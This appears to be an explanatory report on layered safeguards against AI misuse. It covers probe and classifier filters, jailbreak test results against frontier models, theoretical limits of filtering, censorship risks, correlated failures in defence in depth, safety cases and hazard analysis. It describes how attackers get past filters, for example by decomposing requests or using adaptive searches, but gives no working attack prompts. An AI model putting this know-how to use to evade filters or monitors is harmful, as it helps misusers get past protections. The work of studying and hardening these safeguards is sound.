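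In the final version, the cheap check is a linear probe on the activations of Claude Sonnet 4.5. In a month of real traffic, it passed about 5.5 per cent of exchanges to a classifier built from a smaller model, Claude Haiku 4.5. For those exchanges, the system combines the two scores:

z = 0.55·z_probe + 0.45·z_classifier

It blocks the exchange if z is too high. Combining the scores helps because a probe and a text classifier agree less about which exchanges are harmful than two text classifiers do, so one can correct some of the other's mistakes.

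Each example used to train the probe has one label for the whole exchange, but a harmful exchange may start with several harmless sentences. Ordinary training would teach the probe to score those sentences as harmful too. The researchers therefore gave the most weight to the places where the probe's score for harm was highest, and averaged its scores over 16 tokens so that one odd word could not get an answer flagged.

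The researchers compared four designs. They counted an attack as a high-risk vulnerability if it got detailed answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions.

| Design | High-risk vulnerabilities | Attempts by testers | Cost of filtering, with the 2025 design as 100 | Share of real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers (2025 design) | 13 | 695,000 | 100 | 0.073% |
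| Exchange classifier | 2 | 226,000 | 150 | 0.038% |
| Small classifier, then a larger one | 5 | 569,000 | 27.8 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then probe and classifier together | 1 | 198,000 | 3.5 | 0.050% |

Filters have improved most clearly in cost. According to Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, the final version adds about 1 per cent to the cost of running a model, compared with 23.7 per cent for the first system.

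Anthropic also reports that refusals of harmless requests fell 87 per cent, from 0.38 to 0.05 per cent. But when the researchers rebuilt the 2025 design for their comparison, it refused only 0.073 per cent of traffic, which would make the drop about a third. The rest of the reported drop may come from different settings or traffic. The 0.05 per cent is the share of all requests that the system flagged, so it may include a few that were correctly flagged.

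### What "no universal jailbreak" meant

Testers spent an estimated 1,736 hours attacking the final version, and Anthropic says none of them found a universal jailbreak. A universal jailbreak was defined as a single attack that got answers to all eight forbidden questions, each at least half as detailed as an unguarded model's. Language models graded the detail against a list of points for each question.

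An attack that got good answers to only seven of the eight questions would not have counted as a universal jailbreak. The testers did find one high-risk vulnerability, which must have produced answers to six or seven of them. A footnote in the same paper defines a universal jailbreak more loosely, as a strategy that consistently works on most of the questions in a field. The testers seem to have found one by that definition.

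The test also doesn't quite establish that the final version is harder to break than the 2025 design. At the 2025 design's rate, 198,000 attempts would have turned up 3.7 high-risk vulnerabilities on average. If discoveries are independent, the chance of finding one or none at that rate is e^(−3.7)·(1 + 3.7), or about 12 per cent. Slightly better luck for the testers could therefore have changed the main result, but the improvement is probably real, since the exchange classifier gave a similar result.

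Test results also depend heavily on who does the testing. Participants in Anthropic's bounty programme found no universal jailbreak for the third design in the table either, but experts outside the programme found one with a great deal of effort and automated tools.

### Google's probes for Gemini

Kramár and colleagues at Google DeepMind built probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks and tested them on Gemini 2.5 Flash. In this study, the probes checked only the user's input, not the model's answers. Google has since put such probes into public versions of Gemini.

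Very long requests were the main difficulty. A user may paste in hundreds of thousands of words of code with a harmful request somewhere in it. A probe that averaged its score over the whole text missed 99 per cent of such attacks, because a few harmful lines hardly changed the average. Another probe, which used the highest scores in the text, missed none but flagged 44 per cent of long harmless requests.

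The researchers chose a design that averages over ten tokens at a time and takes the highest average. It missed 3 per cent of the long attacks and flagged 1.2 per cent of the long harmless requests, although they had trained it only on short inputs.

The filter did much worse on some other tests. It missed 26 per cent of attacks that developed over several turns, and 42 per cent of attacks that another model had rewritten to look natural. It also flagged 6.7 per cent of harmless questions about cybersecurity, compared with 0.7 per cent of ordinary coding requests.

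These error rates are higher than Anthropic's, but the tasks are different. Few people have an innocent reason to ask how to synthesise a nerve agent, whereas defenders routinely ask about software flaws. A second check helped, as it did in Anthropic's system. When the probe passed its least certain cases, about 8 per cent of requests, to Gemini 2.5 Flash, the two together made fewer errors than either did alone, though the margins of uncertainty were wide. Kramár and colleagues say that their methods do not much reduce the success of attackers who adapt.

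When they set the probe's threshold, they also counted a false alarm on an ordinary request as ten times worse than a missed attack, because real attacks are very rare.

### One million requests

Suppose a service receives one million requests, of which 100 are harmful. Its filter catches 95 per cent of the harmful requests and wrongly blocks 0.05 per cent of the rest. It therefore blocks 95 harmful requests and about 500 harmless ones, so only about 16 per cent of the requests it blocks are harmful.

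In general, if h is the share of requests that are harmful, s the share of those that the filter catches, and f the false positive rate, the share of blocks that are right is

s·h / (s·h + f·(1 − h))

The table changes one number at a time.

| Change to the example | Correct blocks | Wrong blocks | Share of blocks that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 95 | 500 | 16% |
| The filter catches 99% of harmful requests | 99 | 500 | 17% |
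| The false positive rate halves to 0.025% | 95 | 250 | 28% |
| The false positive rate rises to 0.38% | 95 | 3,800 | 2% |
| 1,000 of the million requests are harmful | 950 | 500 | 66% |

Catching more attacks barely changes the share of blocks that are correct, because there are so few attacks to catch. Reducing false alarms changes it much more, which is why Kramár and colleagues weighted them so heavily. But catching four more attacks may matter more than avoiding 250 refusals if the attacks involve nerve agents. The share shows how much to trust a block, but the operator still has to decide how much harm each kind of mistake does.

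Most services can tolerate 500 mistakes in a million requests if the user only sees a refusal. The mistakes would be much more serious if each one closed an account, as in the earlier example of monitoring for copying.

The mistakes also mostly affect certain people. Suppose 10,000 of the million requests are about biology, and all 500 wrong blocks are among them. Then 5 per cent of harmless biology questions are refused, although the overall rate is only 0.05 per cent. Cunningham and colleagues found that their probe flagged harmless scientific requests more often than their text classifiers did. Looser filter settings for verified users can prevent some of these wrong refusals.

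In practice, the operator doesn't know that its filter catches 95 per cent of attacks. Staff can count the mistakes among the 595 blocked requests, but to count the harmful requests that the filter missed, they would have to find them among the 999,405 it let through. Any figure for the catch rate comes from test attacks, and real attackers may use different ones.

### Tests by outsiders

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, works with AI companies to try to break their safeguards. It found universal jailbreaks for every system it tested, according to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which covers models released up to October 2025.

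Jailbreaking now takes more effort, though. An expert took ten minutes to find and use a publicly known weakness that got one model to answer forbidden biology questions. With another model, released six months later, this took more than seven hours and a new jailbreak. The institute expects a novice would need far longer. That is a real improvement, though a novice can copy a jailbreak that an expert has published.

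The institute found the best protection in biology and much weaker protection elsewhere. More capable models were not reliably better protected. In a comparison based on a public competition, a model's score on a science test explained only about a tenth of the variation in how well it resisted attacks (R² = 0.097). The institute attributes the differences mainly to how much effort each company made.

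The Decoder reports that the institute needed six hours to develop a universal jailbreak for the cybersecurity safeguards of a later model, OpenAI's GPT-5.5. OpenAI then updated the safeguards, but a configuration problem kept the institute from checking the final version.

FAR.AI, a research organisation, tests companies' models against the same set of attacks. In July 2026, Timm, Struppek and colleagues tried 1,000 random combinations of known techniques on each model, and 500 more that experts had put together (*AI Security Leaderboard*, 2026). They called a jailbreak universal if it worked more than 75 per cent of the time in at least one of five fields, such as chemical weapons or cyberattacks.

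| Model | Universal jailbreaks in 1,000 random combinations | In 500 expert combinations | Average cost of finding one at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | About $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | About $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | None found |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | None found |

These results cover whole systems, including the models' own refusals, so they don't show how much the filters contributed. But they show that some companies have left out protection that others already use. An attacker can choose the weakest model that is good enough for his purpose, so the public benefits less from the zeros for Claude and GPT than it would if every company achieved them.

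The zeros are also limited because FAR.AI left out every method that adjusts an attack in response to the model's answers, as a persistent attacker would. FAR.AI calls its test a minimum standard and says that passing it does not make a model secure.

*Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (2026) reports that a stronger attack got 92 to 100 per cent of a set of harmful biology requests past Anthropic's deployed classifiers, while the models kept nearly all their ability.

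The last part of that finding matters because attacks that get past filters often make the model worse at the task. Cunningham and colleagues tested two earlier attacks on Claude Opus 4 and found that its score on a test of advanced science questions fell from 74 per cent to 49 per cent under one attack and 32 per cent under the other. The finding above now seems to leave little reason to hope that a jailbroken model would be too impaired to help much with a weapon.

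Outside testing has also improved the filters. Anthropic says that US and UK government testers found several weaknesses in its early classifiers, one of which led it to rethink the design instead of only patching the fault. When Anthropic returned Claude Fable 5 to public use, it published a list of which cyber harms the model's classifiers are and are not designed to block. It also proposed a draft scale for the severity of jailbreaks, which would be more informative than counting them all equally.

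### Why no filter can be complete

A filter evaluates only the text it receives, but harm can depend on things outside that text. Decomposition attacks, which split a harmful request into harmless questions, therefore get around filters as well as refusals. An exchange classifier can connect the questions if they come in one conversation, but not if the user sends them to different companies' AI systems.

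*Breach By A Thousand Leaks* (2024) argues that this problem would remain even if nobody could jailbreak a model, because knowledge is made of interdependent parts, most of which have good uses. It recommends measuring how much a set of answers helps an attacker work out the forbidden information, not only whether each answer is harmful. But a filter that added up what each user had learned would eventually block a diligent student too. The paper accepts that proper defences will make a model less useful to honest people.

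Filters also have mathematical limits. *LLM Censorship* (2023) connects filtering by meaning with classic results about undecidability, which show that no computer program can correctly answer, in every case, certain questions such as whether an arbitrary program will ever stop running. A filter that had to decide whether any piece of code could ever do harm would face much the same problem. This limit applies to the worst case, and a filter may still do well on the code that people actually send.

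Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, prove a result closer to practice. It concerns filters that do much less computing than the model they guard. Nearly all filters fit this description, because they would otherwise cost too much. The proof uses time-lock puzzles, which are messages that are quick to lock but take a long, fixed amount of computing to open. It involves an imaginary model that opens these puzzles and follows the instructions inside. A filter that has to decide before it could open the puzzle cannot tell whether the request inside is harmful.

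Such a model is contrived, as Ball and colleagues concede, and one could object that nobody would build it. They reply that weaknesses in cryptography have often looked contrived until someone used them. They cite a flaw in programs on the Ethereum network that seemed to be a theoretical curiosity until 2016, when thieves used it to take more than $60 million. The warning is fair, but an operator can't use it to estimate how often a particular filter will fail. The proof shows that no filter of this kind can work for every possible model, but one might still work very well for Claude or Gemini.

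Ball and colleagues also conclude that filters outside the model cannot be enough. A probe uses the model's own activations, which may reflect what a disguised request means if the model has worked it out, even when a separate filter has no time to do so. Anthropic likewise expects attackers to find activations harder to manipulate than text. Ball and colleagues' proof therefore partly supports using probes, though it doesn't show that they are safe.

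Ball and colleagues prove that an output filter may be unable to tell some harmful answers from safe ones, even if it has more computing power than the model. They illustrate this with a complicated business plan that cuts costs by quietly steering a firm away from certain kinds of client. An expert might approve the plan and learn about the harm only from its results.

*On the Limits of Support-Preserving Alignment and Bounded Filtering* (Dutt, Mao and Chattopadhyay, 2026) reports experiments on whether filtering has a limit. Safety training usually makes harmful answers less likely without making them impossible. If a model gives a harmful answer with probability a, and the filter misses it with probability m, the user sees it with probability a·m, which is zero only if a or m is zero. In the experiments, more filtering effort reduced the rate of harmful answers, but the rate levelled off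 above zero for every model and filter tested.

This agrees with the theory, but it is weak evidence because Dutt and colleagues counted an answer as harmful if it contained certain keywords. An answer that described an attack in order to warn against it might count, so some of the answers labeled harmful despite the filters may have been harmless.

### The same tools in a censor's hands

A filter can enforce rules about anything. If a government replaced Anthropic's list of weapons topics with a list of banned political opinions, the same method would generate the examples and train the classifiers. Ball and Hackemann (2026), in *Position*, argue that research on controlling AI models in general is open to this kind of misuse. They consider filters and hidden instructions the easiest tools to misuse, because an operator can change them quickly without retraining the model.

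Their best evidence comes from China, which requires AI-generated content to follow "socialist core values". Developers reportedly have to prepare 5,000 to 10,000 questions that their models must refuse to answer, about half of them on political ideology and criticism of the Communist Party. Journalists at the *Financial Times* saw one model, Yi-large, write an answer critical of Xi Jinping and then replace it with a refusal. Ball and Hackemann presume an output filter was responsible.

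Censors have other means, as Ball and Hackemann acknowledge. Governments can ban foreign models, as China has done, and they had word lists long before constitutional classifiers existed. Nobody has measured how much published research on filters has helped censors. It might help them less than it helps companies, because a company loses customers when it blocks harmless requests, while a censor may not mind blocking many harmless remarks to stop one that is forbidden.

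But accuracy also helps censors. People notice when a chatbot refuses to discuss an entire decade, and they may look elsewhere. If it refuses only the few questions that embarrass the government and answers everything else well, many users will never find out that anything is missing.

Some people conclude that research on such controls should stop, or that jailbreaks are worth having because they let citizens get around a censored model, much as VPNs let them get around a blocked website. Ball and Hackemann disagree because models without safeguards would also help criminals and terrorists. They prefer independent audits, standard tests for suppressed information, and enough competing models that people can switch.

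The rules for filters against weapons and cyberattacks can be narrow and public. A list like the one for Fable 5 lets outsiders compare what a filter blocks with what its operator says it should block. Outsiders still have to test for blocks that the list doesn't mention, and a government that wants censorship is unlikely to invite that testing.

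## How much protection do several layers add?

Every control described so far lets something through, so operators use several at once, which engineers call defence in depth. The usual analogy comes from James Reason, a psychologist who studied accidents. He compared safeguards to slices of Swiss cheese, with harm getting through only where the holes in all the slices line up.

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) remarks that "everyone recommends layers and nobody says what a layer is worth". The value of an extra layer depends on how often the layers fail together. Several layers protect well if they fail independently, but they can share a weakness, just as one bubble often leaves holes in neighbouring slices of cheese.

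### Two layers that each miss 5 per cent

Suppose two filters each miss 5 per cent of attacks. If they fail independently, the second misses 5 per cent of whatever gets past the first, so 0.25 per cent of all attacks (0.05 × 0.05) get past both.

Now suppose that a fifth of each filter's misses have a cause that defeats both filters, such as a language missing from the training examples of both. Reliability engineers use the beta-factor model for such common-cause failures. Beta (β) is the share of a layer's failures that come from a shared cause, here 0.2. If Q is the probability that a layer misses an attack, the shared cause defeats both layers with probability βQ. Each layer also fails for its own reasons with probability (1 − β)Q, and both do so on the same attack with probability ((1 − β)Q)². The total is

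P = βQ + ((1 − β)Q)²

With Q at 0.05, this gives 0.01 + 0.0016 = 0.0116. About 1.16 per cent of attacks get through, more than four times as many as with independent failures. (Strictly, the second term applies only when the shared cause is absent, but the correction doesn't change the rounded result.)

Most of the 1.16 per cent comes from the shared cause, and more layers with the same weakness do nothing about it.

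| Layers | Attacks let through per million, independent failures | Attacks let through per million, a fifth of failures shared |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50,000 | 50,000 |
| 2 | 2,500 | 11,600 |
| 3 | 125 | 10,064 |
| 4 | 6 | 10,003 |

Halving β to 0.1 would reduce the leak through two layers to about 0.7 per cent. An operator with two similar filters would therefore gain more protection by making them less alike than by adding a third.

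Engineers can estimate β for pumps and valves from records of past failures. For an AI system, a value measured on test attacks is less reliable, because once an attacker has a wording that defeats both filters, β for that attacker's messages is close to 1.

### Which layers share causes?

Two classifiers trained on similar data probably share many failures. If an operator generates all the training examples from one set of rules, and those rules omit a particular poison, neither classifier will learn to block requests about it. A filter and the model's own refusals can also fail on the same input, since an unusual wording may get past both.

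A classifier and an identity check have much less in common. An attacker might get past the classifier with a cipher and past the identity check with a forged passport, but neither trick works on the other layer. The two can still fail together if the operator relaxes the filters for users who pass the identity check. An impostor who gets Anthropic's Red Team Access, for example, gets past the identity check and most of the cyber filters at once.

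Permission limits and filters work on different things, but an administrator may control both from the same account, so a thief with that administrator's password could switch off both. ATLAS, one of the large detectors at CERN's Large Hadron Collider, avoids a similar weakness. According to Sakharov (2026), in *Physics in Safety and Safety in Physics*, its safety system is separate from the software that runs the detector day to day and can shut equipment down without that software.

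These are judgments about how the controls work. Nobody seems to have measured β for an identity check and a filter on the same service.

### Seven safeguards around one model

Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, measured how a stack of mostly soft controls fails. They put seven safeguards around Vicuna-7B, a small open-weight model with weak safety training. The safeguards included a guard model that classifies requests and answers, two activation probes, a filter for unlikely text and a system prompt that encourages refusal. A search program then adapted to the safeguards as it looked for wordings that would get answers to 100 harmful requests.

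Most of the safeguards did almost nothing against this attack. With none in place, 74 per cent of attempts succeeded. When each safeguard was tested alone, five of the seven left the rate between 72 and 75 per cent, another reduced it to 65, and the guard model reduced it to 3. With all seven in place, 2 per cent of attempts succeeded, which is too close to the guard model's own result to show any benefit from the other six.

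The researchers therefore removed the guard model and tested the other six safeguards. When the program attacked each one separately, 47 per cent of attempts got past all six. When it attacked the six as one system, 57 per cent succeeded. An operator who had only tested the safeguards separately would have overestimated their combined protection, even after allowing for their overlap. The six together still did better than the best single safeguard, which let through 65 per cent, but none of the four pairs they tested did better than its stronger member.

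The overlap can be expressed as a correlation. If two layers miss attacks with probabilities p₁ and p₂, and ρ is the correlation between their misses on the same inputs, both miss with probability

P = p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

The two filters in the earlier example, with their shared fifth, have a correlation of about 0.19.

The failures of two safeguards can be highly correlated even if the safeguards share no flaw, because some harmful requests are easier to get answered than others whatever safeguards are in place. When Alotaibi and Ahmed ran the same attack repeatedly with no safeguards, the successes in any two runs had an average correlation of 0.62. No pair of safeguards had a correlation clearly above that. Allowing for the difficulty of each request removed 71 per cent of the correlation among the six weaker safeguards, but only 34 per cent on a second model with stronger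 safety training. Either cause should worry an operator, since buying a different kind of filter won't make the easy requests harder to get answered.

The stack also refused 83 of 100 harmless requests, compared with 26 for the guard model and 8 for the model with no safeguards. Of those 83 requests, 23 had passed every safeguard when each was tested alone. Combining the safeguards created new refusals because some safeguards change the text that others read or that the model responds to. The harmless requests were counterparts to the harmful ones, so ordinary users would presumably get fewer refusals.

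Both models are old and small, and a stack of stronger safeguards might do better. But the guard model's result also depended on the attack. A different search program got 19 per cent of attempts past it using a thirtieth of the search effort.

### Fixed rules and AI judges on the same actions

*Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* (Yang, 2026), which tested safeguards for AI agents, comes closest to directly comparing hard and soft controls. Before an agent runs a command, such as one that deletes a database, software can check it against fixed patterns, or another language model can judge it. Yang tested 174 patterns and four AI judges on the same 1,119 actions, 560 of which should have been blocked.

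| Pair | Each misses alone | Both should miss if independent | Both missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed rules and a judge | 13.4% and 10.5% | 1.4% | 1.3% |
| Two judges | 10.5% and 10.5% | 1.1% | 5.2% |

The rules and the judge missed actions almost independently of each other, while the two judges missed many of the same actions. In the beta-factor model, a little under half of each judge's misses would have a shared cause.

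Yang also calculates how many independent layers would let through as little as each combination does. Two judges are equivalent to between 1.2 and 1.4 independent layers, and all four judges to only about 1.65. The rules and one judge are equivalent to about 1.9 to 2.1. Using judges from different companies hardly helped, since a DeepSeek model overlapped with the judges from Anthropic and OpenAI about as much as Anthropic's models did with one another.

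Improving one layer can also fail to improve the whole system. Extra rules for cloud services reduced the rule layer's misses by a fifth. But when the rules were combined with any panel of three judges, the system stopped exactly the same actions with the larger rule set as with the smaller one, because the judges already caught what the new rules caught. An operator who looked only at the rule layer's score would have wrongly concluded that the system had become safer.

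However, the rules missed 52.9 per cent of the dangerous actions in one set, mainly about cloud services and similar systems that the standard rules didn't cover. A layer that misses half the attacks lets through about half of what the other layer misses, even if the two are independent. All three sets of actions came from the project that wrote the rules. On a set from another team, the rules and judges overlapped much more, about halfway between independence and complete overlap.

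Yang also did not test either layer against an attacker, and points out that someone who knows the rules' patterns can write a command that matches none of them. The rules are therefore weaker than a permission limit that denies the agent access to the database, which Yang did not test. Yang found no correlation between the rules and the judges on the study's own sets of actions, but does not claim to have shown that they are independent.

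No published study seems to have tested an identity check, a rate limit, a permission limit and a filter on the same service, against the same attackers, both separately and together. The share of attacks that each control would stop once the others are in place is therefore unknown. It is also unknown whether an operator with money for one more control should spend it on a hard one or a soft one.

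### Arguing that the whole is good enough

An operator who cannot measure every overlap still has to decide whether to offer the service. The operator can defend that decision with a safety case, which is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) describes two kinds of safety case for misuse, in which a developer argues either that the model isn't capable of giving dangerous help or that it is capable but the controls keep the risk low.

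In *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*, Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025) work through the argument from controls for an imaginary developer. They follow five-step guidance from the UK AI Security Institute, where some of them work. The developer specifies the attacker and the harm, describes the safeguards, tests them before and after release, and sets out the argument. The attacker in their example has little relevant experience and less than $30,000.

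The first step is to measure the effort needed to get past the safeguards. Experts write a set of harmful requests that a novice would need answered, and testers try to get answers past the refusals and filters. The developer records how many requests each tester gets answered per hour. Testing the safeguards together has an advantage over multiplying their miss rates, because a shared weakness will show up as less time needed to beat them.

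The developer has to measure the delay from account bans separately, because testers who keep losing their accounts spend less time looking for jailbreaks. The developer leaves the accounts open but tells testers when they would have been banned. Another team measures how long it takes to get past the identity check and open a new account, and the developer adds that time to the tester's total for each ban. A tester whose jailbreak never triggers a filter gets no added time, which is realistic.

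The developer then turns effort into expected harm by estimating how long novices would keep trying and how likely they are to succeed after a given time. Suppose that 100 people a year make a serious attempt at a crime that does £10 million of damage when it succeeds. (These numbers are invented.)

| Situation | Chance that an attempt succeeds | Expected damage a year | Added by the AI system |
|---|---|---|---|
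| No AI system | 0.1% | £1 million | – |
| AI system without safeguards | 1% | £10 million | £9 million |
| AI system with safeguards | 0.2% | £2 million | £1 million |

The developer compares the added £1 million with a limit set in advance. Testers cannot determine whether that limit is acceptable.

The last part of the argument concerns time, because a jailbreak posted online could make the safeguards useless overnight. Clymer and colleagues assume that the developer needs a month to notice and correct a rising risk, though they call the month an arbitrary stand-in. In the invented example, a month without working safeguards would add £750,000 of expected damage, and a week about £173,000. The developer has to show that the risk would stay below the limit even if the safeguards suddenly failed and the repair took the whole month. Testing therefore continues after release, and the developer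 runs a bug bounty.

The weakest figures are probably those about attackers. Estimates of how many people would try, and for how long, come partly from expert judgment, and there is little history to check them against. Physicists have misjudged risks even with much better data. In 2008 an electrical fault at the Large Hadron Collider released several tonnes of helium into the tunnel, and Sakharov notes that the flow was well above that of the worst credible accident in an earlier risk analysis. The argument also covers only novices, so it gives no assurance about a well-funded team. But critics can see which assumptions to challenge, which they can't do with a claim of "multiple layers of protection."

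### Looking at the teams as well as the filters

A safety case can miss a failure that nobody thought to test for. Analysts can look for such failures with a hazard analysis of the whole system. In one method, System Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), they list the losses to avoid and draw a diagram of who or what controls each part of the system. They then ask how each control action could cause harm if it were wrong, missing or late, and what might lead to such an error.

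*From Silos to Systems* (Rismani, Dobbe and Moon, 2024) applied STPA to a typical image generator with one classifier for the user's text and another for the finished picture. The diagram includes the team responsible for safety requirements and the team building the product, as well as the image model and both classifiers. The analysis found 16 control actions that could be unsafe.

Several possible failures had little to do with model quality. The product team received no feedback from the output classifier, so it might not learn that the image model was producing pictures that had to be blocked. The safety team could deliver a new filter after launch, or fail to update the input or output filter's thresholds, leaving settings meant for a different product.

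Outdated thresholds show why this analysis should accompany the arithmetic. A technical comparison might suggest a low β because the two classifiers may use different data, and one processes text and the other images. But if the same overworked team maintains the settings for both, one missed deadline can weaken both by leaving their thresholds out of date. Rismani and colleagues note that testing one model in isolation would not reveal hazards of this kind.

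The method doesn't give probabilities. The analysis covered a generic product, drew on interviews and a workshop, and depended heavily on the lead author's judgment, so another analyst might produce a different list. But it took only about 10 to 12 hours for each part of the system once the information was available, so an operator could do a similar analysis before paying for a month of attacks by experts.

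### Do extra layers make people careless?

One objection to defence in depth is that people take less care when they expect another layer to catch their mistakes. *System Safety and Artificial Intelligence* describes a fatal crash in Florida in 2016, when a Tesla on Autopilot drove into a lorry crossing the road. The driver was supposed to be a second layer of protection, but US investigators found that the car's design let him rely too much on the automation and stop paying attention for long periods. The automation could not recognise the crossing lorry, and his reliance on it made him less likely to notice the lorry himself.

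Staff who run AI filters could become careless in the same way, but no study seems to have measured whether they do. There is better evidence that layers can hide faults. In Alotaibi and Ahmed's stack, the guard model stopped nearly everything, so the overall result looked excellent even though most of the other safeguards did almost nothing. If the operator had later replaced the guard model with a worse one, the other six safeguards would have been little help.

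Such a fault can go unnoticed. Suppose a service receives 1,000 attacks a month and has two independent filters that each miss 5 per cent. Together they let through two or three attacks. If one filter silently stops working, 50 get through, but the other still blocks 950, so the staff still see a long list of blocked attacks.

Yang found two faults of this kind. One judge often returned a request for human review instead of a decision. It missed 1.4 per cent of dangerous actions if each request counts as a catch, but 9.8 per cent if nobody does the review. The second fault was that the provider used an older model than the one Yang had requested for 50 of the 112 batches sent to one judge. In 36 of those batches, the only sign was a field in the log. An operator could therefore think it was using two different judges when, for part of the day, both were the same model.

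These are good reasons to test each layer separately, but not to remove one that works. An operator can send harmless test attacks through the service every day and record whether each filter would have blocked them, including later filters, which normally receive only what earlier ones let through. This takes extra computing, and someone has to read the results. The operator should also test the whole stack, since Alotaibi and Ahmed's six safeguards together let through more than expected from their separate results.
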